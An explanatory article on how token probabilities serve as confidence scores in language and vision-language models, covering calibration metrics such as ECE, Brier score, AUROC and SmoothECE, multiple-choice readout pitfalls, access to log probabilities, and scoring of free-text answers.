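# Token probabilities as confidence scores in language and vision-language models, and how well they are calibrated

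## Logits, probabilities and how calibration is measured

A language model is a neural network that continues text. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, where tokens are the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that make up the text. Researchers use these probabilities to measure how sure a model is of its answer. If a model puts 90% on answer "B", a user can expect such answers to be right about nine times in ten only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. Developers seldom publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examines the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and finds calibration results in none of them.

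### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a language model produces one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the logit. It can be negative and has no fixed scale, so it means little on its own. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the vocabulary has only four tokens. (Real ones run to tens or hundreds of thousands.)

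| Next token | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 20.09 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 2 | 7.39 | 0.26 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Perth | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four logits would leave the last column unchanged. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable. Doubling every logit raises "Canberra" from 0.70 to 0.88 but keeps the tokens in the same order. A model can therefore become much more confident without changing any of its top answers. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one fitted number, which can lower the model's confidence, also without changing its top answers.

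The 0.70 is the probability that the text continues with "Canberra", not the probability that Canberra is the capital. The two can differ, for instance when a correct reply could just as well begin with "the", and much of the difficulty in using token probabilities as confidence scores comes from this difference.

### Training stages and image input

A model's logits depend on its stage of training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on example instructions and replies. Preference training then pushes it towards replies that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Post-training means everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on tasks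 with checkable answers, though some papers call all of it "instruction tuning". Post-training often worsens the calibration of base models.

A vision-language model adds an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a feature vector (a list of numbers) for each patch or region. A small network converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for its own tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text of the question. In some designs, the language model instead takes in the image features through separate attention layers. In both cases, the model still produces a logit for every text token, and the softmax still turns logits into probabilities.

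CLIP-type models, which match images with captions and don't generate text, also have "logits", but each is the similarity between an image vector and a caption vector, multiplied by a learned scale. A softmax over these logits compares only the captions the user supplied, whereas a softmax over token logits compares every token in the vocabulary.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Most work on the subject uses the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out for classifiers. Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $y$ for the right answer and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

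$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

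Confidence varies continuously, so a test rarely contains many answers with exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for two image classifiers. The mean confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagrams don't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few answers.

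The expected calibration error (ECE) repairs this by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence within a bin. The absolute value removes the direction of the error. For that reason *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole question set, which is positive when a model is overconfident on balance.

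ECE has a further weakness: it can reach zero with no knowledge of individual cases. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten pictures, of which seven show cats, two show dogs and one a toad. A classifier that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0. The Brier score is less easy to satisfy in this way. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

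$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when each confidence equals the true probability of being right. The score therefore reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isolates the second of these. If $\hat{p}^{+}$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and $\hat{p}^{-}$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

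$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}^{+} > \hat{p}^{-}),$$

with ties counting one half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidences enters the formula, which is why Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration".

A model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer half of their questions correctly. Model A assigns a probability of 0.98 to each right answer and 0.92 to each wrong one, so it ranks them perfectly but is overconfident. Model B assigns 0.50 to every answer, so it is calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

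| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (10 bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Model A ranks its answers perfectly, so discarding those below 0.95 leaves only correct ones. But its wrong answers have a confidence of 92%, which would badly mislead a user who took that figure literally. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for sorting correct answers from wrong ones. Model A is easier to repair, because a suitable rescaling would correct its confidence scores and keep the ranking, while no rescaling would enable Model B to rank its answers. Users need both ECE, which measures calibration, and AUROC, which measures ranking.

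### The accuracy ceiling on ECE

Suppose a model is purely overconfident, so that mean confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin that contains answers. The absolute values in the ECE formula then all open in the same direction and the sum collapses:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

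Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive the equality. The inequality follows at once, because no confidence can exceed 1.

On a test where a consistently overconfident model is right 95% of the time, its ECE cannot exceed 0.05, even if it gives 100% confidence to every mistake. On a test where it is right half the time, the ceiling is 0.50. An ECE of 0.04 on the easy test is therefore four fifths of the maximum, while an ECE of 0.10 on the hard test is only one fifth, even though 0.04 looks better. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also notes that when accuracy is high, a predictor that outputs uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE. The ceiling does not apply to underconfident models. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 0.60 confidence has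 an ECE of 0.35.

The problem also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models C and D both give 0.95 to their right answers and 0.85 to their wrong ones, but C is right 60% of the time and D 80%. With five bins, all these answers fall into the top one. C has a mean confidence of 0.91 and an ECE of 0.31, while D has a mean confidence of 0.93 and an ECE of 0.13. D looks more than twice as well calibrated, even though both models assign confidence to right and wrong answers in the same way. The Brier score also differs, at 0.29 for C and 0.15 for D.

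Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in eight pairs of models on five benchmarks. Each pair compared either a small model with a large one, or a model using extended reasoning with the same model using little or none. The larger the accuracy gap in a pair, the larger the apparent gain in ECE tended to be (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons). They then controlled for accuracy in several ways. One method kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another reweighted the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matched the weaker one's. In the example above, D's right answers would get a weight of 0.75 and its wrong ones a weight of 2, after which both models would have an ECE of 0.31. Depending on the confidence measure and the type of control, the model with the better raw score lost its lead in 0% to 53% of the size comparisons and in up to 65% of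 the reasoning comparisons. Reversals were much more common when the accuracy gap exceeded 10 percentage points.

However, reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that gives 0.8 to every answer and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0. If the same answers are reweighted to an accuracy of 60%, the ECE rises to 0.20. The controlled score is useful for comparing how well two models separate their confidence in right answers from their confidence in wrong ones. Judging whether one model's confidence scores can be taken at face value still requires the raw score, read alongside the accuracy.

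Low accuracy can also produce misleadingly good calibration scores. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChEF*, scored nine early vision-language models by 1 − ECE and found that most were well calibrated. On MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark with images, the models' accuracy ranged from 33% to 66%, against 28% for random choice. Shi and colleagues attributed the good calibration mainly to low accuracy combined with low confidence. A model that guesses blindly among four options and gives each a probability of 0.25 has an ECE of 0, so the result is little evidence of how well calibrated the same models would be if they became more capable.

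High accuracy relative to other models also does not guarantee a low ECE. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which measured stated rather than token confidence, Gemini 3 performed second best but had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice GPT-5.2's. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated, with an accuracy of only 41%.

### Scoring the chosen option or all options

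A model gives each option in a four-option multiple-choice question a probability, and papers differ in how many of the four they score. For example, a model might always give 0.7 to its chosen option and 0.1 to each of the other three, and be right half the time.

If only the choices count, there is one occupied bin, with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.5. The ECE is 0.20.

If all options count, each question contributes four predictions. The one at 0.7 comes true half the time, a gap of 0.20. In the other half of the questions the right answer is among the three remaining options, so each of these comes true in $0.5/3 \approx 0.167$ of cases, a gap of 0.067 from the 0.1 that the model gave it. Chosen options make up a quarter of the predictions and the others three quarters:

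$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.20 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.067 = 0.10$$

The reported error has halved, although the model and its answers are the same. For a model of this shape with $K$ options, the error over all options is $2/K$ times the error over the chosen answers. The two errors are equal when there are two options, but with ten options, an ECE of 0.20 over the chosen answers becomes 0.04 over all options. Averaging over many unlikely options therefore understates the error in the chosen answers, which is the error most users care about.

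A single paper can use both conventions. The calibration charts of Kadavath and colleagues use the probabilities of all options, but their ECE uses only the most likely one, to match other work more closely. The reported ECE therefore does not measure how far the curve in the chart lies from the diagonal. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also scores only the top prediction and states that this disregards the rest. *Confident AI* (2022), by contrast, argues that a calibration measure should ideally cover every softmax output. The choice of convention should depend on how the probabilities will be used. A person deciding whether to accept the model's answer needs the error over chosen options. When software samples tokens from the model's distribution, as chatbots commonly do, the less likely tokens matter too.

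For this second case, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, proposed a measure over the whole vocabulary that pools the probabilities of all tokens in common bins. Most tokens are too rare to compute a separate ECE for each and average the results. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never occurred and another 41% occurred at most ten times. As the number of bins went from 5 to 500, the Full-ECE of a model with 7 billion parameters had a relative standard deviation of about 8%, compared with 45% for the token-by-token average.

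The definition does not fix the scale of Full-ECE. Liu and colleagues first describe it as an average over tokens sampled from the model, which weights each option by its probability and gives 0.16 in the four-option example. Their formula for binned data divides by the number of samples and, taken literally, gives 0.40. Dividing by the number of scored options gives the 0.10 calculated above. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same divisor.

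### Bins and smoothing

ECE also depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. For example, a model might assign a confidence of 0.501 to each of its right answers and 0.499 to each of its wrong ones, with half of its answers right. With five equal-width bins, all answers fall between 0.4 and 0.6, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.50, and the ECE is 0. With ten equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Confidence and accuracy then differ by 0.499 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.499. This second figure hardly reflects a serious fault, because changing each confidence by 0.001 would make the model perfectly calibrated.

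SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, does away with the boundaries. It takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer and averages these differences over neighbouring confidence values, with weights that fall off along a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, \hat{p}_i)\,(o_i - \hat{p}_i)\right| dt$$

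A wider curve smooths more and never raises the score. The procedure uses the one width $\sigma$ at which the score equals $\sigma$, so the user has nothing to tune. In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, the result is about 0.02. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE stays within fixed bounds of the distance to calibration, a guarantee that binned ECE lacks. This distance is roughly the smallest average change in confidence that would make the predictions calibrated.

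*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists SmoothECE as fast to compute on large datasets but somewhat harder to interpret than simpler measures. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes the smoothing width at 0.05, which gives up part of the theory behind SmoothECE but lets readers interpret the results much like a binned ECE with bins of that size.

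It is less clear how much the flaws of binning matter on real data. In the opening illustration by Błasiok and Nakkiran, the same predictions have an ECE of 0.161 with 15 bins and a SmoothECE of 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram (2024) compared binned ECE with another smoothed variant on pretrained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. This suggests that binning does little harm for image classifiers, whose confidence scores spread over many values. It is more of a problem for language models whose confidence is mostly between 0.95 and 1, because ten equal-width bins then put almost every answer in the same bin, where overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others.

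## Reading a confidence from a multiple-choice answer

Measuring calibration requires one confidence score per answer, and multiple-choice questions make this score easiest to get. The possible answers are short and known in advance, so a single set of logits covers all of them and the model doesn't have to generate any text.

### From the prompt to option-token confidence

The prompt contains the question, the options with a letter in front of each, and usually the string "Answer:" at the end. For example:

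> Which city is the capital of Australia?
> A. Canberra
> B. Sydney
> C. Melbourne
> D. Perth
> Answer:

The researcher runs the model once on this prompt and reads the logits at the last position, which score the token that would come directly after "Answer:". For a chat model, the prompt sits inside a template that marks the turns of the user and the assistant, and the researcher reads the logits where the assistant's reply begins. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the word "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, so that a letter is the natural next token. (The template also affects calibration, which a later section covers.)

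The softmax over the whole vocabulary then gives every token a probability $p$. Suppose the four letters receive 0.42, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04. The remaining 0.30 goes to other tokens, such as "The" or "Canberra". Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four letters rescales them to sum to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

| Token | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
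| A | 0.42 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.257 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.086 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.057 |
| All others | 0.30 | – |

The model's answer is A, and its option-token confidence is 0.60. A softmax over the four letters' logits alone gives the same result, because the other tokens cancel out of the fraction.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead divides each option's raw logit by the sum of the options' logits, aiming to measure the models' own preferences more accurately. But the resulting shares depend on the absolute level of the logits, while the model's probabilities depend only on the differences between them. The probabilities in the example fit logits of 4.13, 3.29, 2.19 and 1.78, which would give A a share of 0.36. Adding 15 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers A's share to 0.27. Such shares therefore can't serve as confidence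 scores in a calibration test.

### Margin and entropy

Option-token confidence ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Two other scores take it into account. The margin is the difference between the two most likely options, here $0.600 - 0.257 = 0.343$. The entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the options:

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

The entropy is 0 bits if one option has all the probability and reaches its four-option maximum of 2 bits if each option has 0.25. In the example it is 1.49 bits, about three quarters of the maximum.

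The scores can disagree about which answer is less certain:

| Rescaled probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600, 0.257, 0.086, 0.057 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.49 |
| 0.600, 0.400, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.600, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1.60 |

The second answer is the least certain of the three by margin, because B's probability is close to A's, but the most certain by entropy, because C and D have almost no probability. When there are only two options, all three scores rank answers in the same order. Margin and entropy are useful for ranking answers, for instance to choose which ones a person should check. Neither is a probability of being right, so ECE and the Brier score apply only to the option-token confidence.

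### Format uncertainty and answer uncertainty

Rescaling discards the 0.30 on other tokens. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, explain what this removes. A model can be unsure which option is right (answer uncertainty), and it can also be unsure how to begin its reply (format uncertainty). If $x$ is the prompt and $F$ the event that the reply begins with an option letter, the raw probability of A is a product of the two:

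$$\underbrace{p(A \mid x)}_{0.42} = \underbrace{p(A \mid x, F)}_{0.60} \times \underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{0.70}$$

The raw 0.42 therefore understates how strongly the model favours A over the other options.

He et al. tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, together with their chat versions, on seven tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the base models put little total probability on the letters, and their raw confidence was well below their accuracy. With five worked examples, most of the probability moved to the letters, and raw confidence came close to accuracy. Writing the options as "(A)" instead of "A" had part of the same effect without examples. Uncertainty about format then affects the probability of the opening bracket, and the probability of the letter after it mostly reflects the choice of answer. The chat versions usually began with a letter anyway but were still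 overconfident, so format uncertainty can't explain their miscalibration.

The rescaled 0.60 applies only to replies that begin with a letter. Suppose the model begins the other 30% of its replies with a sentence and chooses A in a fifth of those. Its probability of choosing A across all replies is then $0.42 + 0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.48$. Rescaling is harmless when the letters hold nearly all the probability, or when the model would favour the same options after a different opening.

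### Which token stands for the letter

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually treats "D" and " D" with a leading space as two unrelated tokens. In Llama 3.1 they are numbers 35 and 423 in the vocabulary. A researcher can end the prompt with a colon and read the probability of " D", or add a space after the colon and read the probability of "D". Both methods appear in published work and standard evaluation software.

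Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two on 15 models with MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy was higher for every model when the space and the letter formed one token, and calibration was better for most:

| Model | Accuracy, separate space | Accuracy, joined space | ECE, separate space | ECE, joined space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
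| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.4% | 57.8% | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 0.039 | 0.049 |

The choice also changed the ranking of the models, with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct first when the space was separate and Qwen 2.5 72B first when it was joined. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, the joined form raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B by more than 11 percentage points. The likely reason is that tokenizers produce the joined form by default when "Answer: D" appears in ordinary text, so models have seen it far more often in training. The joined form doesn't always improve calibration, as the last row of the table shows, but it is still the better default. If a paper doesn't state which form it used,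 the resulting uncertainty in its ECE can be larger than the difference between two models.

Some tokenizers split a numeric label such as " 10" into a space and a number. If every option begins with the same space token, the first token can't distinguish between them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found this problem with a published prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 5. Adding a space before each rating raised the options' total probability on a small Qwen3 model from about 0.00001 to 0.99, but the 0.99 was the probability of the space token that all five ratings now shared.

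When the labels are whole words or phrases, the usual method multiplies the probabilities of their tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this gives longer labels lower scores, whatever they mean. Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty, but it gives higher scores to labels whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. For example, "Kingdom" is nearly certain after "United", which raises the label's average. Single-letter labels avoid both problems because each is only one token.

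### Option order, labels and examples

A model's confidence on the same question can change when the options are reordered, because models often favour a particular letter or position. In the *Mind the Gap* experiments, shuffling the options or replacing letters with numbers hardly affected the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. But putting the options before the question lowered accuracy by about 16 points and raised the ECE from 0.005 to 0.027, even with the joined space.

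Many individual answers can change even when the average stays stable. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They recorded the most likely letter and the answer in the written reply. In five of the six models, the option with the most likely letter varied more than the option chosen in the written reply. A common remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average each option's probabilities. If Canberra gets 0.60 as option A but 0.40 as option D, the average of 0.50 depends less on its position than either figure does.

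Examples in the prompt can also introduce a bias. In one set of prompts, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the format with a dummy question that included the line "Answer: C". With these prompts, C was Llama 2 70B Chat's most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly.

### When the reply doesn't begin with the answer

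Option-token confidence relies on the model giving its answer immediately. Chat models often begin with words such as "Sure", or refuse to answer, and the letter probabilities may then have little to do with the eventual reply. To measure how often the two disagree, Wang and colleagues let the models write full replies and used a trained classifier to extract the chosen option. On 414 opinion-survey questions, the most likely letter differed from the written answer in up to 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat, partly because the model often refused. On MMLU, where refusals matter less, the rate was 51% for the same model, 13% for the 70B version and between 9% and 15% for the Mistral models.

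The mismatch also lowered measured accuracy. Llama 2 7B Chat got 41.0% of the MMLU questions right when scored on its written answers, but only 34.9% when scored on its most likely letter. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt than the most likely letters were. The two were equally robust only in the one model where they usually agreed.

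Later models have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter. They then began the model's reply with a fixed answer stem, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows their results on MMLU. Adaptive calibration error is a variant of ECE that adjusts its bins to the data.

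| Model | Letter comes first, no stem | Letter comes first, with stem | Calibration error, no stem | Calibration error, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

Adding a stem takes almost no extra work and improved calibration in all four models, though only Llama 3.1 improved much. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt was less reliable and lowered accuracy on several benchmarks. The stem also helps when the first token is a letter that doesn't name an option. For example, the reply "A possible answer could be C" begins with the token "A", which a first-token readout would count as option A.

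A high probability on the first token is therefore not evidence that the model is sure of its answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B wrote free-form replies to school mathematics problems. It gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely less than one in a million. Forcing the model to start with less likely tokens did not reduce its accuracy in proportion. The base model spread its probability much more evenly, yet its accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth.

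### How much rescaling can hide

Rescaling produces a normal-looking confidence even if the model gives the options almost no probability. If the four letters had probabilities of 0.00042, 0.00018, 0.00006 and 0.00004, A would still get a confidence of 0.60. Such scores can still be informative. When Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the letters, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option in 63% of MMLU questions, although the right letter was the most likely token overall in just 6%.

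The readout can also fail completely. Guo, Zhang and colleagues showed models a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply. Three Qwen3 models nearly always started by answering the quoted question instead. The median total probability of the five numbers was between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-8}$, and the rescaled forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. With the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUROC rose to 0.62, but the Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

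The same study found a related fault in lm-polygraph, a widely available software library for estimating uncertainty. One of its scores, P(True), is the probability of the token "True" when the prompt asks the model whether a given answer is correct. On the Qwen3 models, the combined probability of "True" and "False" had a median of at most $10^{-7}$, because the models were about to write an option letter or a label instead. Without rescaling, the library's score ranked MMLU answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Rescaling "True" against "False" at the same position raised the AUROC to 0.66 on MMLU and to 0.86 on the open trivia questions of TriviaQA.

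Rescaling thus made one score informative and left the other at chance, although the options had almost no probability in either case. A low total is a sign that the model is about to write something other than one of the options, but only a comparison with the right answers can show whether the score is still informative. Guo, Zhang and colleagues propose treating a median total below one half as a warning. They also recommend looking at the most likely token in the whole vocabulary and letting the model continue for a few tokens to see what it writes. Researchers should repeat these checks after adding a stem, because the stem may change how the options split into tokens.

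### Access to token probabilities

All of these checks require token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit. Users of a commercial model get only what the provider's programming interface (API) returns, usually the natural logarithm of the probability of each generated token and of a few alternatives. A log probability of −0.87 corresponds to a probability of 0.42.

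OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that returns log probabilities for the tokens of a reply. It notes that support for settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. For GPT-4o, *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface returns the 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the option letters. Even if a letter were missing, the list would give a good approximation, because that letter's probability could be at most 0.05. But OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

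OpenAI's newer models give less access to log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that the interface rejects requests for them from the original GPT-5 series with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In the users' tests, GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 did return log probabilities. GPT-5.1 gave up to five alternatives per token, while the other three produced server errors when a user asked for more than one, although a later post reports 20 for GPT-5.4. With a single log probability, a user would learn the 0.42 in the example but could not compute the rescaled 0.60, the margin or the entropy. Another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of log probabilities is empty when the user forces the reply into a fixed format, which would otherwise be a convenient way to get a bare letter.

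The user in that post had turned reasoning off to get log probabilities at all. Turning reasoning off is no longer possible with OpenAI's strongest models. The lowest reasoning setting for GPT-6 Astra is "low", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* rules out "none" for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the restriction on reasoning models still applies, neither returns token probabilities. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra and, according to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6, in that family too, so these recent models are more likely to return them. The evidence for Google and Anthropic is older. *MORABLES* found no way to get token probabilities from Gemini Flash 2.0 or Claude 3.5, but their current models may differ.

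Outsiders therefore often cannot measure the token calibration of leading commercial models, and published results are missing too. The review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none for nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and six with downloadable weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3). The models' reports include dozens of other benchmark results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the review as an illustration rather than a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. They name one earlier exception, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which documented how calibration changed with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other researchers can fill the gap for the six open-weight families by running the models on existing multiple-choice benchmarks, which already supply the right answers.

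## Scoring a free-text answer

An answer letter is a single token, so one softmax can score it. A free-text answer has many tokens, each with its own probability, and a confidence score has to combine them into one number. It also has to account for the many different strings that can express the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call defining confidence for open-ended text an open problem, and researchers use several scores that measure different things.

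### The probability of a whole answer

The probability of each token depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens already written. By the chain rule of probability, an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens has the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the sequence probability, the chance that the model would write exactly this string if it sampled from its own distribution. Suppose the model answers "The capital is Canberra" and gives the four words, each of them one token, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5. The sequence probability is then

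$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.34.$$

Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers, as it does with option labels of several tokens, because no probability can exceed 1. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a sequence probability of about 0.006, even if every word is right.

The usual remedy is to take the $T$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

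$$p(y \mid x)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The geometric mean for the Canberra answer is 0.76. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean, here 1.31, although some papers, including *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), use "perplexity" to mean the logarithm of that inverse. Ranking answers by confidence gives the same order with all three measures.

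Multiplying an answer's token probabilities gives the probability that the model writes that exact string. Length normalisation replaces this product with the geometric mean, which isn't the probability of any event, so there is no general reason why it should match accuracy. *SeSE* (2025) points out that normalising also assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. That is doubtful, because an answer that makes ten factual claims has more chances to be wrong than an answer that makes one.

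The mean can also hide a single doubtful word:

| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 100 tokens at 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the token at 0.10 in the second row is a date or a name, the whole answer is probably wrong, even though the geometric mean is 0.88. Some researchers therefore score an answer by its least likely token, and *HD-NDEs* (2025) uses both the worst-token and the average-token score as baselines. But the minimum can be too low for a good answer, because a harmless choice between two opening words can produce a low-probability token that sets the score for the whole answer.

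### Weighting tokens by relevance

A weighted mean avoids some of both problems by giving more influence to the tokens that carry the answer:

$$\exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1$$

If "Canberra" gets a weight of 0.7 and the other three words get 0.1 each, the example's score falls from 0.76 to 0.59, because the doubtful token has the most weight. If "The" had a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" had 0.9, the weighted score would be 0.84, while the unweighted score would still be 0.76.

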